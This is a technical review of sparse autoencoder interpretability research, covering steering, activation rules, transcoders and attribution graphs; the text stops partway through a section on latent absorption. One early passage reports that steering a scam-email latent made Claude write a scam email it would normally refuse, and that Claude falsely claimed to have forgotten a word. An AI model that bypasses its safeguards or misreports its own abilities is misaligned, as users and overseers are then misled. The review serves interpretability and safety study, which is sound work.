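To steer a model with a latent, researchers hold its coefficient at a chosen value while the model runs, adding the difference to the activation as Cunningham and colleagues did. Templeton and colleagues chose multiples of the highest value they had observed for the latent:

- At 10 times the maximum for the Golden Gate Bridge latent, Claude said that it was the bridge.
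- At 3 times the maximum for the code error latent, Claude predicted an error message for correct code. At −5 times, it predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.
- At 5 times the maximum for a latent that responds to functions that add, Claude was asked about code that multiplies 1 by 2. It answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum.

The researchers had named the latents from the texts that activate them, so the steering results are independent evidence for the names. However, the steering values are far outside the normal range. The experiments show that a direction *can* produce a behaviour, but they are weaker evidence about its role at ordinary strengths.

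Templeton and colleagues also found latents for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, security vulnerabilities and biological weapons. Steering with a latent for scam emails made Claude write a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do. In another test, they asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed to have forgotten it, although a transformer cannot do this. Raising a latent for internal conflict to twice its maximum activation made Claude reveal the word and admit that it could not forget it.

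Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into these discoveries. A wide range of training text will include many stories about lies and killer robots, and a model can represent the concept of lying without lying itself. When users ask Claude about itself, latents for dangerous AI and for consciousness become active, but Claude may use the dangerous-AI latents only to explain that it is meant to be harmless. Templeton and colleagues state that their work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety".

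The critical notes also raise doubts about coverage. Only seven of the 22 safety-related latents listed for the smallest dictionary were matched to counterparts in the list for the largest. The true number is probably higher because, as a commenter pointed out, the lists were not exhaustive.

Individual examples also don't show how precise steering is, but He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on hundreds of prompts in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They picked a latent that was active while a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters refused a harmful request, then added a multiple of its direction to the residual stream. On the XSTest prompts, this raised refusals of harmful requests from 68.5% to 95.0%, but it also raised refusals of harmless ones from 3.2% to 51.6%. Steering with a random latent cut refusals of harmful requests to 2.3%.

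The random latent may not have made the model more compliant. He and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot", so incoherent text would count as compliance. They suspect that strong steering disrupts the model in general, because refusals also fell to nearly zero when they steered too strongly with the refusal latent.

### Why the L1 penalty shrinks coefficients

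The earlier example, in which a single latent has to reproduce the number 2, showed that the L1 penalty makes coefficients too small. For any penalty strength λ, the loss in that example is

(2 − f)² + λf

Its slope, −2(2 − f) + λ, is zero at f = 2 − λ/2, so λ = 0.4 turns 2 into 1.8.

The reduction is λ/2 at any strength, so weak features lose a larger fraction of their strength. With λ = 0.4, a strength of 0.5 becomes 0.3, and anything below 0.2 becomes zero. Researchers who want fewer active latents have to raise λ, which increases the shrinkage.

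Rescaling the coefficients after training only partly corrects the effect of the L1 penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) kept each SAE's choice of active latents and recalculated the best coefficients for them. For SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, the coefficients went up on average, as expected, and the reconstructions improved but were still worse than those of an SAE trained without the penalty. The penalty must therefore also affect which latents fire or which directions the SAE learns.

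### Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK

The encoder determines whether a latent is active and, if so, how strongly. With a ReLU, both depend on one number, *zᵢ*, the encoder's value for latent *i* before the ReLU. Interference from other features can make *zᵢ* slightly positive when the latent should be off. Lowering the constant in the encoder would remove this false positive but also reduce every genuine coefficient. The newer rules avoid this trade-off by determining activity and strength separately.

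Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), give each latent a gate and a separate magnitude:

gateᵢ = eᵢ · (x − b) + gᵢ

fᵢ = ReLU(sᵢ eᵢ · (x − b) + mᵢ) if gateᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

The gate and the magnitude share the vector *eᵢ* but have separate constants, *gᵢ* and *mᵢ*. The scale *sᵢ* is learned. The L1 penalty applies only to positive gate values, so it no longer pulls the magnitudes down. Another loss term trains the gate values to reconstruct the activation on their own. Without it, training would not push the gates to open for useful latents, because the on/off step passes no gradient back to them.

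On models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as standard SAEs for a comparable reconstruction, and they essentially eliminated shrinkage. Each training step of a Gated SAE takes up to 50% more compute, so the researchers gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents. Human raters who did not know which kind of SAE a latent came from found the two kinds similarly interpretable.

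The JumpReLU, which many of the same Google DeepMind researchers applied to SAEs three months later, is simpler. Each latent has a learned threshold, *θᵢ*:

fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

The loss replaces the L1 penalty with λ times the number of active latents, which earlier researchers could not use because it lacked a gradient. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, noticed that the average loss over many activations changes smoothly with the threshold. They estimate the gradient of this average from the activations whose *zᵢ* falls within a narrow window around the threshold. They use these activations to estimate how much the reconstruction would suffer, and how many latents would switch off, if the threshold rose a little.

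"Jumping Ahead" compared the three rules on Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of about 131,000 latents and 8 billion training tokens. For a given L0, JumpReLU consistently gave better reconstructions than Gated SAEs, and equal or slightly better ones than TopK. The paper calls this a mild improvement. JumpReLU and TopK both produced more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. Such latents tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary. Raters again found the latents from all three rules similarly interpretable.

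TopK has no penalty at all. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, adapted it from a 2013 method. The encoder keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero:

fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ is among the k largest, and 0 otherwise

The loss is just the squared error, |x − x̂|². The researcher sets L0 directly by choosing *k*, instead of training several SAEs to find a suitable λ. In OpenAI's tests, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU at a given L0, and about as well as Gated SAEs. Its advantage over ReLU grew with the size of the dictionary. When Gao and colleagues recalculated the coefficients as before, those of TopK SAEs did not tend to rise, so TopK had removed the shrinkage.

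Gao and colleagues name one obvious weakness: every token gets exactly *k* latents, however simple or complex it is. BatchTopK, which Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda proposed later in 2024, fixes only the average. For a batch of *B* activations, it keeps the *B* × *k* largest values in the whole batch:

fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ is among the B × k largest in the batch, and 0 otherwise

After training, a fixed threshold replaces this rule, so a token's latents don't depend on the other texts in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues reported better reconstructions than TopK's on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and results comparable to JumpReLU's.

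The table below applies each rule to made-up encoder values for two tokens and five latents. It omits gated SAEs because, with the shared vector, their encoder is equivalent to a JumpReLU.

| Rule | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder values | 2.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, −0.4 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 |
| ReLU | 2.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 |
| ReLU, constants lowered by 0.4 | 1.6, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0 |
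| JumpReLU, threshold 0.4 | 2.0, 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.8, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 2.0, 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2, 1.1, 0, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 2.0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0, 0 |

If the values of 0.3 and below are false positives, JumpReLU removes them and keeps the rest. TopK does the same for the first token but drops two genuine latents from the second. BatchTopK keeps one of those two but drops a weaker latent from the first token.

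The newer rules also remove many of the weak activations that critics of the Golden Gate Bridge label complained about. Gao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small by writing a simple word-pattern description of each latent. The descriptions matched over 1.5 times as large a share of activations for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly more false positives. But the human ratings hardly differed between rules, so most of the proven gain is in reconstruction.

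### Sixteen million latents for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues used TopK to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. They also trained many smaller SAEs and fitted a scaling law for the share of variance that an SAE with *n* latents, *k* of them active, fails to explain:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With k = 32, the formula gives an error of about 0.36 for a million latents and 0.30 for 16 million. The second term does not depend on *n*, so the predicted error stays above about 0.20 however large the dictionary is. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain noise, or some other structure that a sparse sum of directions cannot capture. The formula must eventually fail as the dictionary grows, because an SAE with infinitely many latents could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by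 giving each its own latent, without explaining anything. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same error.

The GPT-4 SAE looks much better on some measures than on others. Its reconstructions recovered 98.2% of the loss, but Gao and colleagues, like Bricken and colleagues before them, thought that measure overstated the quality of the reconstructions. They instead estimated that GPT-4 with the reconstructions in place was only as good as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They add that many of the latents' activations on random text, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning.

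### Dead latents

Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in OpenAI's SAEs died. Two changes reduced this to 7% in the SAE with 16 million latents. Each latent's encoder vector starts out equal to its decoder direction, and an auxiliary loss trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. This loss gives dead latents a gradient again, so they can start contributing to the reconstruction.

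Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, regard such fixes as treating a symptom. In their view, latents die because many directions in a large dictionary are similar. A small change in the activation can then change which latents give the best sparse description, and a one-step encoder cannot learn such an unstable mapping. They tested this on artificial data with 1,024 known directions in 256 dimensions. Every method worked fairly well when the directions were unrelated, but 97.7% of the latents in a TopK SAE died when the directions overlapped heavily.

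Their alternative goes back to a penalty on the coefficients, in two parts:

loss = ½|x − x̂|² + λ₁(w₁f₁ + … + w_m f_m) + λ₂(f₁² + … + f_m²)

The weight *wᵢ* is small for latents that are usually strong, which limits their shrinkage, and large for latents that are usually weak. The squared penalty favours sharing the work among similar latents: two coefficients of 1 cost 1² + 1² = 2, while a single coefficient of 2 costs 4. On artificial data with heavy overlap, this reduced the share of dead latents to 40.9%. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 latents, were:

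| Approximate L0 | Dead: TopK | Dead: new method | Explained variance: TopK | Explained variance: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
| 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

The new method keeps more latents alive but reconstructs the activations much less well. The comparison also disadvantages TopK, because Chaudhry and colleagues ran it without the auxiliary loss that its developers rely on. Training was also short, at about 400 million tokens, so it may not have included the text that would activate rare latents. The 80% figure therefore doesn't apply to TopK as researchers normally use it.

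The cause of the improvement is also not entirely clear. In one passage, Chaudhry and colleagues say the weights penalise the most active latents hardest, but their formula does the reverse. The squared penalty is a likelier cause, since SAEs that used only the weights often collapsed.

### Open dictionaries and the rules in use

Few research groups can afford to train SAEs for every layer of a large model, so most use dictionaries that others have released. He et al. at Alibaba compare four such collections with their own. Some of the collections include transcoders, which are related to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input.

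| Collection | Models | Activations | Latents per dictionary | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | residual stream, attention, MLP; also transcoders | 16,000 to 256,000 | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | residual stream, attention, MLP; also transcoders | 32,000 or 128,000 | TopK |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | residual stream, attention, MLP; also transcoders | 16,000 to 256,000 | JumpReLU |
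| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | residual stream | 32,000 to 80,000 | TopK |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | residual stream, attention, MLP | 16,000 or 65,000 | JumpReLU |

The last two date from 2026. Qwen-Scope covers base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions. He et al. trained their SAEs on the instruction-tuned versions that people use, and promised to release the weights later. For the 8B model, their SAEs cover only the residual stream in the first nine layers.

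Much of the computation needed to train these collections is due to their size. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so the encoder and decoder of one SAE with 131,072 latents contain about 1.07 billion parameters. Covering the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output in all 32 layers takes 96 such SAEs, which together would have about 103 billion parameters, nearly 13 times as many as the model itself. He and colleagues reduced the computation by using smaller dictionaries and smaller models. They used 14 Nvidia H20 graphics processors and between 5 and 9 billion tokens for each model.

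JumpReLU and TopK are now the standard choices for published collections, and Chaudhry and colleagues count BatchTopK alongside them among the leading methods. *Llama Scope* (2024) uses TopK for its better balance of sparsity and reconstruction, and *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of how models reason, uses it to avoid shrinkage. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones but still rely on a hard cut-off of this kind. TopK is easier to set to an exact L0, while JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. This difference has narrowed because JumpReLU's developers also devised a version of the penalty that targets a chosen average L0, and He and colleagues trained their SAEs to targets of 80 and 160.

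## Attributing an output to latents instead of tokens, from 2024

Input attribution formulas do not require the scored items to be tokens, so they can also show which latents matter for an answer. From 2024, researchers used them first to rank latents by their effect on an output, and then to map how latents affect one another.

### Scoring latents

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measure a latent's effect by comparing two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They choose a metric *m*, here the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". They run the model on the first prompt, but change one latent's coefficient from its usual value, *c*, to its value on the second prompt, *c′*. The resulting change in *m* is the latent's effect. Measuring every latent this way would take a separate run for each, so they estimate the effects with one of two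 formulas:

gradient estimate = (c′ − c) · ∂m/∂c

integrated gradients estimate = (c′ − c) · (average of ∂m/∂c at ten points between c′ and c)

The second prompt is the reference input. If there is only one prompt, *c′* is zero, and the gradient estimate is minus the coefficient times the gradient. The sign is negative because the formula then estimates the effect of removing the latent.

Suppose a latent raises *m* by 2 as its coefficient goes from 0 to 1, and has no effect beyond that. If its coefficient is 4, removing it lowers *m* by 2. The gradient at 4 is 0, so the gradient estimate is also 0. Integrated gradients uses ten points: 0, 0.4, 0.8 and so on up to 3.6. The gradient is 2 at the first three and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.6 and the estimate is −4 × 0.6 = −2.4. With more points, the estimate would approach −2.

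Marks and colleagues found the gradient estimate accurate for most latents but too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients were much more accurate there but require more computation, partly because the calculation cannot cover two latents at once if one feeds into the other.

### Sparse feature circuits

A circuit is a part of a model that accounts for a particular behaviour. Marks and colleagues build circuits from latents in three steps:

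1. Train or download SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. Write each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error term, ε, which is whatever the SAE misses.
2. Estimate the effect on *m* of every latent and every error term, and average over many prompts. Those above a threshold become the circuit's nodes.
3. Estimate the effects that pass from one node to another in the same way. Those above a second threshold become the edges.

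Because the sum includes ε, the model's output is unchanged. In the SAEs for Pythia-70M, the error terms accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. Keeping them shows how much of a behaviour the latents leave unexplained, although nobody can interpret an error term itself.

Marks and colleagues tested the method on subject-verb agreement. They set everything outside a circuit to its average value and calculated

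faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing)

About 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, and about 500 in Gemma 2 2B. Circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half. The comparison is biased towards the SAEs, since each error term is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Removing the error terms in the residual stream severely damaged the circuits. Marks and colleagues also count single dimensions of the residual stream as neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits of neurons can be small too.

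The circuits are still informative. In "The girl that the teacher sees", the verb that follows has to agree with "girl", not "teacher". In Pythia-70M, some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and others make singular or plural verbs more likely. The clause latents help the model keep track of whether "girl" is singular or plural after it reads "teacher". Marks and colleagues cut the circuit to 86 nodes so that they could label it by hand, which lowered its faithfulness to 0.21, so the labelled circuit accounts for only about a fifth of the behaviour.

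### Removing an unwanted cue with SHIFT

Marks and colleagues also used circuits to repair a classifier. They trained it to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could match the labels by using gender instead of profession.

Their procedure, SHIFT, finds the circuit behind the classifier's decisions, and a person then reads through the circuit's latents and ablates those that seem irrelevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of the circuit's 67 latents irrelevant in Pythia-70M, and 43 of 46 in Gemma 2 2B. An optional last step retrains the classifier on the same biased data with those latents still ablated.

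The results below come from a balanced test set. Gender accuracy is the classifier's accuracy when its answers are scored against gender instead of profession, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is the combination of profession and gender, out of four, with the lowest accuracy.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
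|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| Ablating neurons, chosen using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
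| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

With retraining, SHIFT came close to a classifier trained on balanced data, even though it used no such data. Ablating random latents had almost no effect, so the choice of latents mattered. But for Gemma, SHIFT without retraining did much worse than the concept bottleneck, a classifier that sees only how closely an activation matches each of a set of concept vectors. The cue was also easy to spot. Someone looking for a less familiar bias might not recognise which latents to remove, and Marks and colleagues accept that different people may label the same latent differently.

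### Transcoders

SAEs make it hard to follow a computation through an MLP layer. Dunefsky and Chlenski explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a latent is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A gradient can estimate how one latent affects another on a given prompt, but the estimate may be quite different on another prompt.

A transcoder avoids this by imitating the MLP layer instead of describing an activation. Its encoder reads the layer's input, and its decoder predicts the layer's output:

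fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · input + aᵢ)

MLP output ≈ b + f₁d₁ + … + f_m d_m

Suppose latent *i* belongs to one layer's transcoder and latent *j* to a later one. Latent *i* adds fᵢ(dᵢ · eⱼ) to the value of *j* before the ReLU, through the residual stream. The dot product is a weight that is the same for every prompt. If it is 0.5, latent *i* contributes 2 when its coefficient fᵢ is 4, and 0.5 when fᵢ is 1.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic's Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. This shortens the explanation when a model repeats a step. On a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer version collapsed into the first layer. But the model may actually use the repeated steps, in which case the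 shorter explanation misdescribes it.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When transcoders replaced all the MLP layers in the 18-layer model, its most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so predictable tokens did not inflate the result. A substitute that predicts a different token on half of these prompts is not a safe basis for explaining the original model.

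They therefore build a separate *local* replacement model for each prompt. It adds back the transcoders' errors at every layer and position and fixes the attention weights at their values on that prompt, so its output matches the original model's exactly. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, which applies the method to GPT-2 Small, makes the same distinction between full and local replacement models.

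### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model gets from a prompt to an output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents at each position, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. An edge from node *s* to node *t* has the strength

edge = (coefficient of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight covers every direct route from *s* to *t*, including routes through the fixed attention layers. The edges into a latent add up to its value before the activation rule, so edges of 3, 1.5 and −0.5 give a value of 4. This property resembles the completeness axiom, but applies to every latent in the model instead of only to the output.

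Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They ignore the edges' signs, rescale those into each node to add up to one, and sum the influence along all paths to the output, as CAGE does for generated text. They then keep only the most influential nodes. The pruned graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. It often still has hundreds of nodes, which researchers sort by hand into groups with related meanings.

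For the prompt about Michael Jordan, the graph of the 18-layer model has two main paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to latents that promote sports in general. The other runs from latents for Michael Jordan to latents for basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Suppressing either the sport group or the Jordan group had a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the other group, as expected if the paths are parallel. The real mechanism is more complicated than the toy neuron that fires when both names are present. The Jordan group includes latents for "Michael", for the full name and for other celebrities, as well as a polysemantic latent that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

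### From Dallas to Austin

The companion study by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applies these graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". Token scores would presumably be high for "capital", "state" and "Dallas" whether the model had memorised a similar sentence or had first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

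In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which promote "Austin" together with latents for naming a capital. There is also a direct path from Dallas to Austin, and the model seems to use both. The Kobe Bryant example also found latents for an unmentioned state, but it only ranked them by effect. The graph also shows what activates such latents and what they act on.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening in the original model:

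- Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but hardly affected those for naming a capital. The model then gave other state capitals.
- Suppressing the latents for naming a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals.
- Replacing the Texas latents with California latents, taken from a prompt about Oakland, changed the answer to "Sacramento".

The swap is the most convincing of these because the expected result is a specific new answer. If the model had relied only on the shortcut, changing the state should not have produced the new state's capital.

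Graphs can also show that a model plans ahead. Before Claude wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, latents for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. Steering at that position changed the line's final word, but the same steering at other positions had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in about half the poems they examined.

### Where the graphs fail

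These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even those explanations capture only a small part of the mechanism.

The most serious limit is that attention is frozen. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model should continue with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the interesting part, which is why the model attended to it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model answered B because it attended to the letter B, but not how it determined that B was correct. Token scores would give nearly as much information in both cases.

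Error terms can hide the mechanism too. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for malware written with odd spelling and capitalisation, and Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes on the distorted words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Inactive latents also matter. Claude has latents for being unable to answer, and latents for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing what kept those latents off, but a standard graph includes only active latents.

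A graph may also misrepresent the original model. Its estimates of how much one latent influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of actual ablations. One layer after a change, the effects in the local replacement model resembled those in the original, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Some of the interventions are also weaker tests than they seem, because the method guarantees that certain latents will respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and put more weight on changes in the model's output.

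Researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended the method, in work introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. The OpenMOSS group has added sparse attention units to the graphs to address the attention problem, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, lets users generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. For each attention unit, Neuronpedia lists the features at both positions that contribute most to one attending to the other. The "Aunt Sally" graph lacks this information, though Neuronpedia so far provides it for a much smaller model than Claude.

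### Latents near the cutoff

Graphs built from SAEs usually rely on the assumption that an intervention changes the strength of the active latents but not which latents are active. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tested this assumption, mainly on TopK SAEs, where a small change can push one latent out of the top *k* and let another in.

For example, let k = 2 and suppose three latents have encoder values of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.95. An intervention in the previous layer changes them to 2.0, 0.9 and 1.0:

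| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients before | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Standard prediction | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| True coefficients after | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Li divides the size of the prediction's error by the size of the true change, which gives 0.95 here. Predicting no change would give 1.

Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to all the encoder values, including those of inactive latents, and then picks the top *k* again. On five public pairs of SAEs for small Pythia models, ablating one latent changed which latents the next layer's SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. For the pair that Li studied most closely, the median error was 0.739 for the standard graph and 0.121 for the margin graph. With ReLU SAEs, the standard graph's error was only 0.075, because a ReLU coefficient shrinks gradually to zero instead of jumping.

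The margin graph predicted the latents better than the standard graph did, but it was worse at predicting the model's output. Li put each graph's predicted coefficients back into Pythia-70M and measured how well they predicted the effect of an ablation on subject-verb agreement. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.146 logits for the standard graph and 0.285 for the margin graph. The margin graph also did worse than assuming the ablation had no effect, which gave an average error of 0.237.

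The SAE's error term explains this result. When one latent replaces another, the reconstruction jumps by more than the activation moves, and the error term changes to cancel the excess. Li's test held the error term fixed. Much of the switching between latents therefore seems to come from the SAE's selection rule rather than the model, which is a reason for caution when using a graph to describe what an intervention "turned on". Li tested this on only one task and did not test cross-layer transcoders, which may have a similar problem because their JumpReLU rule also makes coefficients jump at a threshold.

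A single intervention requires neither prediction, because rerunning the relevant part of the model gives the exact answer. On an Nvidia A100, rerunning it for 48 interventions took 2.93 milliseconds, while the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds.

### From a latent back to the tokens

Attribution can also run in the other direction, with a latent's activation as the output to explain. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on what attention layers produce. An attention head forms a weighted sum of values from different positions, so a latent's value before the ReLU splits exactly into one contribution per position. Leaving out constants, it is

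sum over positions s and heads h of (attention weight of h on s) × (eᵢₕ · value of h at s)

where *eᵢₕ* is the part of the latent's encoder vector that reads from head *h*. With a single head, suppose one earlier position has a weight of 0.6 and a dot product of 5, and another has a weight of 0.4 and a dot product of 0.5. They contribute 3.0 and 0.2.

One of Kissane and colleagues' latents fires on the second "black" in text such as "blackboard: shared black" and promotes "board". Splitting the latent's value by position shows which earlier part of the text it depends on. The latent was fairly reliable. In a million tokens, they found 68 places where the pattern occurred but the latent did not fire. After reading these, they judged that "board" was not a sensible prediction there.

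These scores apply to positions, not tokens, so Kissane and colleagues repeat the calculation through earlier attention layers. This requires frozen attention, as the attribution graphs do, and it cannot pass through MLP layers because they are not linear.

Gradients can pass through every layer. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* uses them on a classifier that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from text based on clinical records. If ψᵢ is the importance of latent *i* to the diagnosis, the score of input entry *k* is

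Φₖ = ψ₁ · ∂f₁/∂xₖ + … + ψ_m · ∂f_m/∂xₖ

If two latents have importances of 2 and 1, and their gradients for an input entry are 0.5 and −0.4, that entry's score is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6.

The study's main claim is that an SAE makes token scores more stable, meaning they change less when the input changes slightly. This held for a neural network trained to combine six attribution methods. On one measure, where lower is better, adding the SAE reduced the network's score for Alzheimer's patients from 5.05 to 1.62, while gradient × activation hardly changed (5.61 to 5.63). But the combined method's training objective included the stability measures, so its improvement on them is weak evidence that SAEs help in general. Stability also doesn't show that scores are correct, because a method that always gave the same scores would be perfectly stable.

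### Reading a latent's role from the weights

All these methods need a prompt. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* avoids this by working from the model's weights, which give each token two scores for a latent:

input score of a token = (encoder vector) · (the token's embedding)

output score of a token = (latent's direction, rescaled) · (the token's output vector)

The study counts a latent as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if the scores are concentrated on a few tokens. An average of 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B qualified by output scores, with more in the first and last layers than in the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none qualified in the early layers and over half did in the last. The input scores showed the opposite trend, which suggests that early latents mostly recognise tokens and late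 ones mostly predict them.

The exact percentages mean little because the researchers set each cutoff at the median for one chosen layer. The trends across layers are more reliable, since they held when the cutoffs were changed. Ablations also supported the output scores. Removing a semantic latent changed the logit of its top token more than removing a comparable non-semantic one in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer.

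Other latents affect what their position attends to. The study used weights to identify latents that seemed likely to have a strong effect. In each test, ablating them changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much, at the median, as ablating matched controls.

However, weights show every effect a latent could have, including some that never occur. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest weights between transcoder latents connect latents with no obvious relation, some of which are never active together. When they adjusted the weights for how often latents were active together, more of the strongest connections made sense. But this adjustment requires text again, and it hides cases where one latent consistently keeps another inactive.

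## Split, absorbed and unstable latents, from 2024

Researchers who rank latents or draw graphs of them assume that a latent fires whenever its feature is present, and that another training run would find much the same latents. Work since 2024 has shown that both assumptions often fail.

### Splitting

Splitting occurs when one broad latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrow latents in a larger one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an early example from Bricken and colleagues. A latent for base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text.

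This happens because the autoencoder is trained to keep few latents active. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for punctuation in general and another for commas, so a comma activates both. If the comma latent's direction also includes whatever all punctuation marks share, one active latent is enough. Once every mark has a latent like this, the general one is redundant and disappears. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that the language model may still use the general category, even though the dictionary no longer has a latent for it.

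Some splits are harmless. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Anyone looking for tokens that start with L can find both latents and combine them.

### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still exists but doesn't fire on some of the tokens it should. Chanin and colleagues studied a latent that fires on tokens starting with S. It had an F1 score of 0.81, a measure that is high only if a classifier finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. But it did not fire on "short", and a latent for variants of that word fired instead.

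Counting active latents shows why training produces this. Let *s* be the direction for "starts with S" and *h* the direction for the word "short", with both of length 1 and perpendicular. The activation is *s* for a word like "snake" and *s + h* for "short". An SAE can reconstruct both exactly in two ways:

| | Separate latents: *s* and *h* | Absorbed: *s* and (*s + h*)/√2 |
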